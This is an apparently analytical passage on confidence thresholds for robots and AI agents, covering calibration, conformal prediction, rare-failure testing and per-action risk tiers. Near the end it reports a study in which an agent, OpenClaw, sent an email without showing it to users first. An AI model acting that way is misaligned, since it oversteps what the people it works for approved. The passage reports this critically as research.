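Gaus and colleagues tested this by leaving a fifth of the activities out of training and then showing them to the model. On EGO4D, the model was more confident on average about unseen activities (0.738) than familiar ones (0.663). A random unseen activity got a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar one only 35% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The figure was 42% on GTEA and 49% on iAssist. On EGO4D, it rose to 67% when the left-out activities were the rarest ones, which were probably easier to tell apart from the rest.

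Disagreement between altered copies of a model does better than disagreement between movements sampled from the unaltered model. Lee and Har ran 6,000 simulated attempts with changes to the objects' positions, the objects' appearance or the surroundings. Comparing the movements of a robot model and four altered copies gave an average AUROC of 0.866, while comparing five movements sampled from the unaltered model gave 0.814. Sampling gave its warnings slightly earlier on average. The copies had their lowest AUROC, 0.640, on a set of tasks with objects in new positions, where sampling scored 0.484.

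Another test used a real arm that had been trained to put a green cup in a box and was then given a black cup. Over 50 attempts, 20 of which failed, the altered copies scored 0.862 and sampling scored 0.803. A detector that measured how unfamiliar the scene was to the model scored higher, at 0.948, but its results in simulation ranged from 0.542 to 0.968. The size of the changes made to the copies also has to be tuned. In trials with the green cup, changes of the right size gave an AUROC of 0.75, while changes three times as large gave 0.40. Finding the right size required data from ten failed attempts, so even this method, which requires no extra training, needs some failures for tuning.

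Keller and colleagues use a single model to measure how unfamiliar a scene is. They compare the model's internal representation of the scene with those of its training demonstrations, and the score rises as the scene gets further from all of them. Their fastest version scored 500 starting situations in 0.8 minutes, compared with 38.8 minutes for a method that uses two models. It was about as good as the two-model method at ranking ten tasks by how often the robot failed. A score based on token probabilities was no better than chance.

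However, counting the training demonstrations for each task ranked the tasks equally well. Within a task, the best unfamiliarity score had an AUROC of only 0.61 for predicting failures. An operator could therefore use such a score to decide which tasks a robot should attempt, but it is much less useful for predicting which attempt at a familiar task will fail. This is partly because repeated attempts from the same starting position often had different results by chance, which no score computed beforehand could predict.

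The scores were more useful within a task when Keller and colleagues deliberately changed the inputs. Blacking out the wrist camera produced a high score every time, and the robot failed every attempt. But mild image noise also raised the wrist camera's score without reducing success. Unfamiliarity is a reason to check, but it doesn't by itself give the probability of error that Chow's rule requires.

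A single score for the whole scene can also miss a fault. When the arm's reported position was off by 3 cm, the fastest version detected the fault no better than chance, while a separate score for the arm's readings detected it every time. Separate scores for each camera, the instruction and the arm would also show a person where to look first.

Gaus and colleagues recommend that a robot use a cautious fallback or a dedicated novelty detector whenever it may be facing something new. The check for novelty should come before the confidence threshold, because a model can be more confident about unfamiliar inputs than about familiar ones. The operator still has to decide how unfamiliar a scene must be before the robot stops, since a very sensitive detector would also stop it for harmless image noise.

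## Testing the threshold and knowing when the data are too few

If an operator tries several cut-offs on labelled cases and keeps the one with the lowest average cost, its average cost will usually be higher in service. Suppose five cut-offs all have a true average cost of 1.00. Measured on a few hundred cases, some will come out slightly above 1.00 and others slightly below, and the operator will pick one that came out below. Part of the measured advantage of a cut-off chosen this way is usually luck, which won't carry over to new cases.

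The operator should therefore divide the labelled cases into calibration cases and test cases before choosing a threshold. The operator uses the calibration cases to choose the threshold, then freezes it and measures coverage, errors and cost on the test cases. If the results are disappointing and the operator adjusts the threshold, those test cases have become calibration cases, and the next test needs new test cases.

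Near-copies of a case should not appear in both the calibration and test data. Derner kept matched pairs and near-duplicates of his household instructions on the same side of the split, because a system fitted on one version of a task has an unfair advantage on the other. He put all the instructions he had seen while developing his prompts in the calibration data.

Even 432 calibration instructions were too few to settle whether the votes-only version of Derner's system, using Gemma without a reasoning step, would carry out clear instructions or question them all. Derner drew 2,000 new calibration sets at random from the same instructions and refitted the system on each. With 51% of the sets, it would have questioned every clear instruction. Any operator can redraw the calibration cases in this way to see whether the robot's decisions change.

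The number of cases needed depends on how close the measured accuracy is to the break-even point. Suppose a model correctly diagnoses 11 of 35 dropped objects, or 31%, in staged tests like Pathak and Krishna's. Its true accuracy could plausibly be from about 19% to 48%. If a question costs 3, the break-even point is 59%, which is above that whole range, so 35 cases are enough. If a question costs 6, the break-even point of 24% lies inside the range, and the operator needs more cases.

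The operator also has to repeat the procedure after any change to the model, the robot or the setting. A supplier's update, a new camera or a move to another building can change how confidence relates to accuracy. Keeping an old correction can be worse than having none. Derner cites research in which corrections fitted in one setting made calibration worse in about a third of the cases where they were applied to another.

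### How KnowNo decides when to ask

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses a set of calibration cases to choose a cut-off with a guaranteed average success rate. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, applied it to a robot planner called KnowNo. Suppose someone tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. A language model generates four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the software adds E, "an option not listed here". The software then prompts the model to pick the right option and records the probability it assigns to each letter.

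To find the cut-off, the team used 400 calibration scenarios for which they knew the right option. They scored each scenario as one minus the probability the model gave the right option, then sorted the scores from lowest to highest. For a target of 85%, the basic method uses the score in position 401 × 0.85, rounded up, which is the 341st. If that score is 0.8, KnowNo keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.2.

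In the kitchen, the model might give the plastic bowl 0.5, the metal bowl 0.3, and every other option less than 0.2. Two options remain, so the robot asks the person to choose. If only one had remained, the robot would have acted. If none of the options the robot offers is right, the person stops the robot.

The guarantee assumes that a new request comes from the same mix as the calibration scenarios. Its score is then equally likely to take any of the 401 places when ranked with the calibration scores. The chance that it is among the lowest 341 is 341/401, or just over 85%, and in all those cases the system keeps the right option.

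This argument doesn't require the model's probabilities to be accurate. With a worse model, more options remain and the robot asks for help more often. GPT-3.5, for example, tended to favour options D and E regardless of their content. In tests without the physical robot, KnowNo still met its 85% target with GPT-3.5 but asked for help in 86% of the kitchen tasks, compared with 67% with PaLM 2, the model used in the main experiments.

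An unlucky set of 400 scenarios can still produce a cut-off that lets too many errors through. The operator has to calibrate for about 89% success to be 99% sure that the cut-off from one set gives at least 85%.

For an errand with several steps, Ren and colleagues score the whole errand by the lowest probability the model gave to any correct step, and they use the same cut-off at every step. The guarantee covers the whole errand, so it accounts for how acceptable risks at each of ten steps can add up to an unacceptable one.

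On real robots, the results with PaLM 2 were:

| Task and method | Target | Right plan | Task completed | Tasks with a request for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food, KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Sorting toy food, never asking | none | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen tasks, KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen tasks, never asking | none | 62% | 51% | 0% |

Ren and colleagues also tried a simpler rule, which adds options in order of probability until their total passes a set level. When they tuned it to produce the right plan equally often, it asked for help in 81% of the kitchen tasks.

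### What the guarantee covers

KnowNo's guarantee, like a cap on the executed error rate, applies to an average over cases like those used for calibration, not to any particular action. If few requests involved the microwave, a robot could get all of them wrong and still meet an 85% target. The guarantee also counts opening the wrong drawer and heating the metal bowl as one failure each, regardless of how much harm they do. To protect people from the more harmful error, an operator has to calibrate on the microwave requests separately or give them a stricter rule.

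A guarantee of 85% success also allows the error rate among the robot's unassisted actions to be well above 15% or as low as zero. In the kitchen, KnowNo acted without help in 33 of every 100 tasks, and its plan was wrong in 13 of every 100. If all 13 were among the 33, the executed error rate was 39%. If all 13 were among the tasks where it asked for help, the executed error rate was zero, because the person would have stopped the robot each time.

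The guarantee also applies only to the plan. The kitchen robot had the right plan in 87% of tasks but completed only 76%, below the 85% target, because it sometimes failed to carry out the plan. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee for completed tasks assumes that the robot's movements succeed, the objects present are described correctly and the person answers faithfully.

*Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (Wang, He and Kantaros, 2024) extended the method to teams of robots that choose their actions in turn. In 110 simulated household scenarios with up to 15 robots, the planner found the right plan 94.59% of the time with a target of 90%, and 96.57% with a target of 95%. At those two targets, it needed help with 4.4% and 8.1% of decisions when using GPT-3.5, and with 25% and 40% when using Llama 2 7B, a weaker model. Wang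 and colleagues assumed that the robots carried out every action without error, so the planner's success rates should be compared with KnowNo's 87%, not its 76%.

The calibration used 30 examples per scenario, which leaves little choice of cut-off. With the scores ranked from lowest to highest, a target of 95% puts the cut-off at position 31 × 0.95 = 29.45, rounded up to 30, so the method has to use the highest score. A target of 99% would need a 31st score, which doesn't exist, so the planner would have to keep every option and always ask. Targets of 99% and 99.99% require at least 99 and 9,999 calibration cases, respectively.

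### Testing thresholds on whole tasks

An operator can calibrate KnowNo from written scenarios, because the right option in each scenario stays the same whatever the threshold. With a robot arm, the threshold determines when an expert takes over, which changes the arm's later position and confidence. In *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026) therefore test each possible threshold by running complete tasks.

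The R2-VLA system estimates how far each planned movement is from what an expert would do, and hands that step to an expert if the estimate exceeds the threshold. To choose the threshold, the researchers fix ten candidates in advance, run 200 tasks with each one and count the failures. If the target is 80% success, a threshold with a true failure rate of exactly 20% would produce 40 failures on average, but could produce fewer by chance. The software calculates how likely that threshold would be to produce as few failures as the candidate did, and the candidate passes if this probability is small enough. R2-VLA then uses the passing candidate that calls on the expert least often.

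Testing more candidate thresholds raises the chance that a bad one passes by luck. With a 5% limit, an inadequate threshold passes at most one time in 20. But if ten candidates were all inadequate and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one passed could be as high as 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Liu and colleagues therefore use the Bonferroni correction, dividing the 5% by ten and requiring a probability of at most 0.5%. A single candidate could pass with 30 failures in 200 runs, but each of ten candidates must have 25 or fewer.

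Some methods leave out this margin. *FUSE* (Zhang and Carlone, 2026) uses the most permissive cut-off that keeps the error rate among answered calibration questions at or below a chosen cap, set at 20% in the paper. A model that answered 300 calibration questions and got 60 wrong would meet that cap, but its true error rate could plausibly be as high as 24%.

The margin shrinks as the number of runs grows. The next table shows this for one robot model, π0-FAST, on the LIBERO tasks that test spatial arrangement, with a target of 80% success. The second column is calculated from the binomial formula, and the others are experimental results.

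| Calibration runs per candidate | Most failures that can pass | Success on new runs | Steps handed to the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 (4%) | 84.0% | 51.2% |
| 100 | 9 (9%) | 83.6% | 50.4% |
| 200 | 25 (12.5%) | 83.2% | 44.6% |
| 400 | 59 (14.8%) | 83.7% | 40.8% |

More calibration data barely changed the success rate, but it let the robot do more of the work itself.

R2-VLA reached its target success rate in 11 of 12 combinations of three robot models and four sets of simulated tasks. It narrowly missed in the other, with 78.9% against a target of 80%. For the robot model π0-FAST, average success rose from 62.8% without help to 72.0% when R2-VLA chose which steps to hand over to an expert. Handing over the same share of steps at random raised it only to 65.5%, so R2-VLA chose useful moments to ask for help. But the targets allowed between 20% and 65% of tasks to fail, which is far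 too many where a failure could hurt someone. The expert was also another computer model. For π0-FAST, a person in that role would have to take over 49% of the steps on average, which is close to driving the robot by remote control.

With 200 runs and a target of 80%, a threshold can pass only if at least 87.5% of its calibration runs succeed. On new runs, the success rate in the three task sets with that target was 78.9% to 83.2%. Some decline is normal because the chosen threshold may have done well in calibration partly by chance, but chance is unlikely to explain the drop in all three. The calibration runs may have been easier than the new ones. An operator who sees a drop like this should find the cause before relying on the guarantee, even if the new runs still meet the target.

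R2-VLA also stores the expert's corrections and uses them later, so its behaviour changes even when the underlying model stays the same. After each batch of corrections, Liu and colleagues calibrate again on new runs. They divide the 5% allowance among the rounds, so each of five rounds gets 1%. This is practical in simulation, but on a real arm, ten candidates with 200 runs each would take about 33 hours at a minute per run, not counting the time to put the objects back.

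### How many clean trials rule out a rare harm

A failure rate of 20% soon shows up in testing, but a failure that happens once in 10,000 actions probably won't. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is

(1 − p)^n

The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Unless n is very small, the bound is close to 3/n.

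This gives the upper bound of about 2% for CATWAY's 142 unsafe test instructions. A robot that executed one unsafe instruction in 200 would still have about an even chance of passing all 142. The bound is based on the 142 instructions rather than all 852 decisions by the six configurations, which would lower it to about 0.35%. The configurations are different systems that faced the same instructions, so pooling their decisions wouldn't show how any one of them would handle new instructions.

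The number of trials rises quickly as the acceptable rate falls:

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Time at five minutes each, day and night |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 25 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 10 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 15 weeks |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 29 years |

These numbers apply only if no trial fails. To allow for one failure and still show a rate below 1 in 10,000, an operator needs about 47,000 trials. The trials must also resemble real use. Thirty thousand runs across the same dry floor provide little evidence about a wet one, and if the software is updated during testing, the operator has to start the count again.

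The operator can run fewer trials by staging a known hazard. Suppose a delivery robot meets a wet ramp on 1% of its journeys. If it crosses a staged wet ramp 300 times without falling, its chance of falling on one is probably below 1%, so wet ramps cause falls on fewer than about 1 in 10,000 journeys. The operator would have needed 30,000 ordinary journeys to show this. However, staging works only for hazards that the operator has thought of, and only if the estimate of how often the robot meets them is right.

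### The average action and the one at the threshold

Even 30,000 error-free trials may not show that the threshold is right. They put an upper bound on the executed error rate, which is an average over all the actions the robot took, but Chow's rule concerns the least certain actions that the robot still takes. If an error is 10,000 times as bad as declining, the threshold is 0.9999, and an action exactly at the threshold should go wrong once in 10,000 times.

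Suppose a robot acts 30,000 times. It is practically certain to be right in 29,700 of those actions, but the other 300 are close to the threshold and each has a 0.5% chance of being wrong. The robot can expect 1.5 errors in total, or 1 in 20,000, which is half the rate of 1 in 10,000 that the rule allows. But each of the 300 borderline actions is 50 times as risky as the rule allows, so the robot should have declined them all.

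To detect this, the operator has to count errors among the borderline actions separately. If all 300 go well, the error rate among them is probably below 1%, but 1% is 100 times the permitted rate. Showing that the error rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 borderline actions, or three million actions in all if the share of borderline actions stays the same.

Testing is much more practical when errors are less serious. In the wet-floor example, the robot should say "dry" only if it is more than 99.5% sure, so an answer at the threshold may be wrong one time in 200. About 600 answers near the threshold, all correct, would be enough to support that figure, and an operator could collect them in a few weeks by wetting floors on purpose.

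### What simulation can add

A fast enough simulator can run 30,000 trials overnight, and nobody gets hurt when the robot fails. It can repeat the same situation with each candidate threshold, as R2-VLA's calibration does, and it can present dangerous situations far more often than they occur in real life. This makes it good at finding failures. If a simulated robot drives off a kerb whenever the sun is low, that failure is worth checking for outdoors.

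A record without failures in simulation is weaker evidence, because the 3/n bound then applies only to the simulated world. Suppose reflections from polished floors cause errors in a robot's depth camera that lead to a fall once in 5,000 real journeys, but the simulator has no reflections. A million simulated journeys without a fall would give an upper bound of 3 in a million, while the true rate is about 67 times as high. Running more simulations would move the bound further below the true rate.

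Simulators can also leave out the steps where a task fails. Planning tests that assume perfect movements would have missed the 11-point gap between the rates of correct plans and completed tasks in KnowNo's kitchen experiment. Simulating a person who always answers correctly hides the errors that occur when real people give the robot wrong answers.

An operator can check a simulator against common failures. For example, if it predicts that the robot will drop 5% of cups, a few hundred real attempts will show whether that is roughly right. If the simulator gets common failures wrong, the operator has no reason to trust its estimates of rare ones. Even if it gets them right, it may omit whatever causes the rare failures, so simulation can't replace the missing real trials.

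### Protection that doesn't depend on the threshold

When an error is thousands of times as bad as declining, an operator can calculate the threshold but usually can't verify by testing alone that the robot's confidence is accurate enough for the threshold to be used. The robot then needs protection that still works when its confidence is wrong.

Limits on speed and force reduce the harm an error can do. Halving the speed of a moving arm cuts its kinetic energy to a quarter. If such limits make an error 100 times as bad as declining, instead of 10,000 times, the threshold falls from 0.9999 to 0.99. The operator then needs about 300 error-free trials near the threshold instead of 30,000. The limits are also easier to test than the robot's judgement, because a technician can measure the force of an impact directly. They don't help with every danger, though, since a slow robot can still hand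 someone the wrong medicine.

A second sensor can catch errors that the first one misses. Suppose a camera misses 1 drop-off in 100, and a downward-facing distance sensor also misses 1 in 100. If their failures are independent, both miss the same drop-off only once in 10,000 times, and the operator can check each sensor with a few hundred trials. But rain or darkness might affect both. If such shared causes make the distance sensor fail in a tenth of the cases where the camera fails, and it misses 1% of the rest, both sensors miss about 1 drop-off in 900. The operator should therefore test the second sensor in conditions where the first fails, as well as on ordinary pavement.

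A person can make the decision instead if they have time and can see something the robot can't. Asking someone to approve every action is a poor safeguard if the robot is nearly always right, because they will soon approve without looking. Uber's test car in Tempe relied on an operator who was watching her phone. Whoever runs a robot fleet can measure how often reviewers miss errors by occasionally sending them a request that is known to be wrong and that the robot can't carry out. If the reviewers catch all 300 of 300 such requests, they probably miss fewer than 1 in 100.

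## Whether the threshold should differ by type of action

A household robot's mistakes range from wasting a minute of someone's time to giving them the wrong medicine. Under Chow's rule, actions whose mistakes differ this much in severity should have very different thresholds. But a single threshold is simpler to set, test and explain, so separate thresholds are worth using only if they improve the robot's decisions enough to justify the extra work.

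### One threshold or two

Suppose people ask a robot equally often where a mug is and to hand them their medicine. A wrong answer about the mug costs 2, and handing over the wrong medicine costs 100. Asking a clarifying question costs 1 and always reveals the correct action, which itself costs nothing. The robot's confidence is calibrated and, for both kinds of request, spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.

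With separate thresholds, the mug's threshold is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5, so the robot always answers. It is wrong 25% of the time, so the average cost is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 per request.

The threshold for medicine is 1 − 1/100 = 0.99. The robot's confidence is below that in 0.49/0.5 = 98% of cases, so asking adds an average cost of 0.98 per medicine request. In the other 2% it acts and is wrong 0.5% of the time, which adds 0.02 × 0.005 × 100 = 0.01. The average cost is therefore 0.99 per medicine request, and (0.5 + 0.99)/2 = 0.745 over both kinds of request.

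With a shared threshold, an error is equally likely to involve the mug or the medicine, so it costs 51 on average. The best shared threshold is therefore 1 − 1/51, or about 0.98. The robot then asks a question for 96% of requests of each type. The questions cost 0.96 per request and the remaining errors add 0.02, for a total of 0.98, compared with 1 if the robot asked every time.

The shared threshold is also worse for medicine. The robot hands over the wrong medicine in about 1 in 2,600 requests, compared with 1 in 10,000 under separate thresholds. If mug requests became ten times as common as medicine requests, the best shared threshold would fall to about 0.91, and 1 in 119 medicine requests would end in an error.

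The saving from separate thresholds depends on how much the costs differ. If the two errors cost 80 and 100, the saving is only about 0.0001 per request. Each extra type of action also needs its own test cases, so a designer should set separate thresholds only for actions whose costs differ several-fold.

### Tests of separate rules

*Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers* (Latif, Sandu and colleagues, 2026) applies Chow's reasoning to voice agents, which carry out spoken commands with software tools. In the paper's example, a correct action adds 1 to the agent's score and asking a question subtracts 0.3. The agent needs a confidence of 0.85 to take a reversible action that subtracts 1 if it is wrong, and 0.97 to take an irreversible one that subtracts 10.

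Few commands reach the higher threshold, because several doubts combine. An agent might be 95% sure that someone was speaking to it, 95% sure that the speaker was entitled to give the command and 95% sure that it heard the words correctly. If these doubts are independent, it is only 86% sure of all three, which is enough to read out the weather but not to place an order.

To test the value of knowing the type of action, Latif and colleagues removed the risk information from a system that decided whether to act, then retuned it to ask questions as often as before. The overall rate of wrong actions hardly changed, but wrong high-risk actions became 65 times as common in simulation and five times as common on recordings from smart glasses, where payments, messages and device control counted as high-risk.

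*Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion with a simulated rover that repairs power units and delivers cargo at an uncrewed lunar base. A language model proposes each step, and a separate rule decides whether the rover may take it. The strict rule requires the rover to verify every condition for every action. The lax rule allows any action unless the rover knows that a condition is false. The mixed rule is lax for reversible actions and strict for irreversible ones.

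| Rule | Trials with a hazardous action | Missions completed | Median mission time | Median time relative to the fastest run of the same mission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict for all | 0% | 25 of 27 | 1,098 s | 1.50 |
| Lax for all | about 7% | 24 of 27 | 801 s | 1.13 |
| Mixed | 0% | 25 of 27 | 991 s | 1.10 |

The hazard rates come from 21,000 simplified trials per rule in which the sensor readings were always correct, and the other columns come from a detailed physics simulation. Typical hazards were removing a module from a live power unit and setting cargo down on a stand that was already occupied, so the cargo fell to the ground. Before an irreversible action, the mixed rule usually required only one extra label reading, which took 5.7 seconds.

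The strict rule could also leave the rover stuck. The rover needed an empty gripper to read a label, but before putting down an object it had to verify that the spot was free. In 319 trials it ran out of planning attempts while unsure what it was holding. A strict threshold for harmless actions can therefore prevent a robot from gathering the evidence it needs for dangerous ones.

These rules depend on whether the rover has verified a fact, not on a confidence threshold. But the mixed rule in effect sets a threshold near 0 for reversible actions and near 1 for irreversible ones.

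### Three ways to group actions

Haklidir (2026), in *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems*, groups robot actions by reversibility:

| Tier | Examples |
|---|---|
| 1. Reversible | Moving a cup, opening a door |
| 2. Partly reversible | Giving non-critical medication, rearranging furniture |
| 3. Irreversible | Making a surgical incision, discarding items, touching a vulnerable person |

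In Haklidir's proposal, a robot must always get a person's consent for a tier 3 action. For the other tiers, it calculates a score between 0 and 1 from how irreversible the action is, how long ago the person gave consent, how many robots have passed the task along and how vague the request was. In one example, a robot is about to give oral medication three hours after the patient agreed to "daily care". The score is 0.495, above the threshold of 0.45, so the robot asks for consent again. If only one hour had passed, the score would have been 0.445 and the robot would have gone ahead. Haklidir says the weights and the threshold still need calibration, and in this example a small change to either could change whether the robot asks.

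Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, argue that the threshold should depend mainly on reversibility, because it determines whether a failure can be remedied. Reversibility is also easier to judge in advance than the size of the harm. But an action's reversibility doesn't always match how much harm it does. Shredding an empty carton is irreversible but harmless. A robot that wrongly opens the front door can close it again, but by then a resident with dementia may have walked out. Reversibility reduces the harm from an error only if someone notices the error and corrects it in time.

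Safety engineers rate the harm more directly. ISO 13849, a standard for machine controls, includes a chart that uses three questions to determine how reliable a protective function must be, from level a (lowest) to level e (highest):

| Injury | Exposure to the hazard | Person may be able to avoid it | Person can scarcely avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | Seldom or short | a | b |
| Slight | Frequent or long | b | c |
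| Serious | Seldom or short | c | d |
| Serious | Frequent or long | d | e |

An article in PAPERmaking! (2017) points out that the chart is optional and assumes the worst case, in which the hazardous event is certain to occur. That assumption suits the chart's purpose of deciding how dependable a guard or an emergency stop should be. The letters don't give the cost of an error, so a designer can't put them into Chow's formula.

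The three questions are still useful for estimating that cost. Suppose a wrong arm movement does 10,000 units of harm if it hits someone. If a person is within reach during one movement in ten, and can step back in time nine times out of ten, the average cost is 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 100. If the robot's camera shows a person within reach, the robot should use 10,000 × 0.1 = 1,000 instead. It should include the one-in-ten chance that someone is nearby only when it can't tell whether anyone is there now.

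ISO 26262, the equivalent standard for road vehicles, classifies hazardous events, each of which is a hazard in a particular driving situation. Engineers analyse the situations first, then rate each event by the severity of the possible injury, how often the situation arises and whether the driver could control it. Kugler Maag, a consultancy, gives the example of headlights that fail on a dark, winding country road. The same failure in a lit car park would be a different event with a lower rating.

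A designer could also group actions by who carries them out, setting one threshold for the robot's own movements and a lower one for instructions to people. This is the simplest scheme to apply, but it relies on people checking the instructions, and many of the drivers who followed wrong directions had no way to check them.

### An example with seven types

The following table combines severity, reversibility and the chance that someone catches the error. All the numbers are assumptions, only to show the method, and a correct action has zero loss.

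| Type of action | Cost of a wrong action | Cost of declining | Threshold | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saying where an object is | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | Name the likeliest places |
| Giving a direction the listener can check | 10 | 1 | 0.9 | Say what is uncertain |
| Carrying a light object through an empty room | 20 | 1 | 0.95 | Slow down and look again |
| Throwing something away | 50 | 1 | 0.98 | Set it aside and ask |
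| Handing over medicine | 100 | 1 | 0.99 | Leave it in place and ask |
| Telling a blind pedestrian to step forward | 1,000 | 5 | 0.995 | Tell them to wait, and why |
| Lifting or supporting a person | 5,000 | 5 | 0.999 | Don't start, and call a carer |

The fallbacks differ between actions as much as the thresholds do. Setting an object aside works for rubbish because it keeps both choices open. The threshold for lifting a person is too high to verify by testing alone, so the robot would also need limits on force and speed.

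Some actions justify thresholds far below those in the table. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) describes a robot that helps without being asked at a probability threshold of only 0.1. That setting saved users the most actions while disrupting relatively few. If doing nothing has no benefit or harm, a threshold of 0.1 implies that the benefit of correct help is nine times the harm of wrong help. That ratio may be reasonable for fetching a plate but would be reckless for medicine.

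### Speech that a person acts on at once

A lower threshold for speech makes sense when the listener can reject the advice. Latif and colleagues used a fixed list that classed information-retrieval tools as low-risk. That is sensible for information about the weather, but wrongly telling someone that the bathroom floor is dry can cause a fall.

The number of errors that someone or something catches in time is a better guide than whether the system speaks or moves. Suppose a wrong decision to cross a road costs 1,000 if nothing intervenes, and waiting at the kerb costs 5:

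| Who crosses | Errors caught in time | Average cost of an error | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sighted pedestrian who follows spoken advice | 99% | 10 | 0.5 |
| A robot pushing a wheelchair, with a separate obstacle sensor | 90% | 100 | 0.95 |
| A blind pedestrian who follows spoken advice | 50% | 500 | 0.99 |

With these invented figures, advice to the blind pedestrian needs a higher threshold than the robot's own movement. A robot can stop when a second sensor detects a car, but it can't undo its advice to cross once the pedestrian has stepped off the kerb. The figure for the sighted pedestrian depends on them continuing to check for cars. If the advice is nearly always right, they may stop checking, and the threshold should then rise.

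Speech, unlike movement, can express doubt. A robot can say "I think the floor is dry, but I haven't looked since this morning", but it can't qualify the act of handing over a pill in the same way. Because a robot can so easily decline to commit itself when it speaks, it should need more confidence to say flatly that the floor is dry. The threshold for qualified advice can be lower, provided that the listener has time to hear the qualification and some way to act on it. Someone about to step off a kerb may not have the time or the means.

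### Objections to fixed types

The threshold shouldn't depend on the type of action alone, because the same action can be harmless in one place and fatal in another, as the first left turn was for the driver who went up an exit ramp. A type called "turn instructions" doesn't distinguish harmless turns from fatal ones.

Defining each type more narrowly solves part of the problem. The lunar rover of Huang and colleagues uses the same picking movement to remove a module from a dead power unit and from a live one, but removing it from the live one permanently damages the connector. The software therefore treats the two removals as different actions and reads the unit's power state before each one. This works when a sensor can detect the fact that matters, but a home robot cannot sense that someone needs the phone number on the back of an old envelope on the floor.

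Actions that seem harmless individually can also cause harm together. In a scenario from Haklidir, a resident tells a home robot to "keep the house tidy". The robot delegates the kitchen to a second robot, which arranges for a third to take away expired food. Each delegation seems minor, but the resident never agreed to have anything thrown away. Haklidir suggests measuring the share of planned actions that fall outside the original permission, so a plan with 5 such actions out of 20 would score 0.25.

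That score would show the drift, but not how much harm it does. A threshold for each step can't detect the drift, so the robot also needs a limit on the total risk of an errand.

Before taking an irreversible step, a robot should also check whether it can finish the task, or at least leave the person no worse off. If it can't empty the dishwasher without help, it shouldn't begin by stacking the plates on the stove. Bhatia and Neuman describe a similar problem with a software agent that pays a non-refundable deposit on a flat and then has to stop because the letting agency demands the user's full bank history. Refusing protects the user's data but loses the deposit.

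Another objection is that the system may assign an action to the wrong type. In the two-request example, suppose the robot applies the 0.5 threshold to 1 in 100 medicine requests. The average cost rises from 0.745 to about 0.865, still below the 0.98 for a shared threshold. But about 1 in 385 medicine requests ends in an error, compared with 1 in 2,600 under the shared threshold. If the robot misclassified 2% of medicine requests, separate thresholds would have no advantage.

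Designers can reduce this risk by having ordinary software assign the type from facts such as which drawer the object came from, and by treating anything the software doesn't recognise as the strictest type. The robot can also account for uncertainty about the type. If there is a 10% chance that a bottle contains medicine, the average cost of an error is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 100 = 11.8, and the threshold is 0.92. A robot that assumed the more likely type would use a threshold of 0.5.

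Finally, a single threshold is easier to audit. An inspector can check one number against one set of test results, while seven types of action need seven sets, each with fewer cases. This is a good reason to keep the number of types small, but not to have only one, because an average over all actions can look fine while the robot mishandles medicine.

A rule that people can read does not necessarily work well. Latif and colleagues tested plain rules such as "if the action is high-risk and the content is doubtful, ask". Before they were tuned on data, these rules did worse overall than every other system that used information about the speaker.

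### When people want to be asked

Frequent prompts lead people to approve without reading, as Haklidir and Bhatia and Neuman both warn. Suppose a robot is 98% sure which medicine to hand over, a wrong choice costs 100, and asking costs 1. Acting without asking has an expected cost of 0.02 × 100 = 2. Asking has an expected cost of 1 if the person catches every error, but if they approve 60% of the wrong choices without reading, it rises to 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.2, which is worse than acting without asking.

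This is a stronger argument against a strict shared threshold than against separate ones. In the two-request example, the robot asks a question in 96% of requests with the shared threshold, but in only 49% with separate thresholds. People have more reason to read a question if the robot hasn't just asked them about something as minor as a mug.

Always requiring confirmation for some types of action carries a greater risk that people will approve prompts without reading them. In the main simulation by Latif and colleagues, where 40% of requests were high-risk, confirming every high-risk action gave slightly better results than tuned thresholds. The tuned thresholds did better when high-risk requests were rarer or asking a question carried a larger penalty. But no real users answered the questions, so the researchers had to assume how often questions succeed. Whether people would still read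 the fiftieth prompt remains untested. Under Haklidir's tiers, a robot that empties the bins would need consent each time, and after a week few people would check the bag before agreeing.

One small study suggests which actions people want to approve. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students complete five tasks with OpenClaw, an AI agent that can read files and send messages. After each task, the students rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting:

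| Task | Stakes, according to the researchers | Trust | Wanted it to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | Low | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | Moderate | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | Moderate | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | Low | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Identify the right file to submit for a grade | High | 3.80 | 2.40 |

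The email stood out, although choosing the wrong file could have done more damage. Pochampally and colleagues attribute this to the email being irreversible and visible to someone else, while the students could still check the file before submitting it. The students objected to the email mostly because of permission, since most of them thought it was adequate or good. One student wanted a final check even after telling the agent to send it.

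The study can't separate the effects of irreversibility and visibility, because both applied to the email. Every student did the tasks in the same order, so some of the difference may come from that order. The version of OpenClaw in the study sent the email without showing it first, and all 20 students commented on that. The students were technically skilled undergraduates at one university, using a software agent with made-up documents and a test email account. The study doesn't show what an older person would want from a robot in the kitchen, or what the students would have wanted after a month of prompts.

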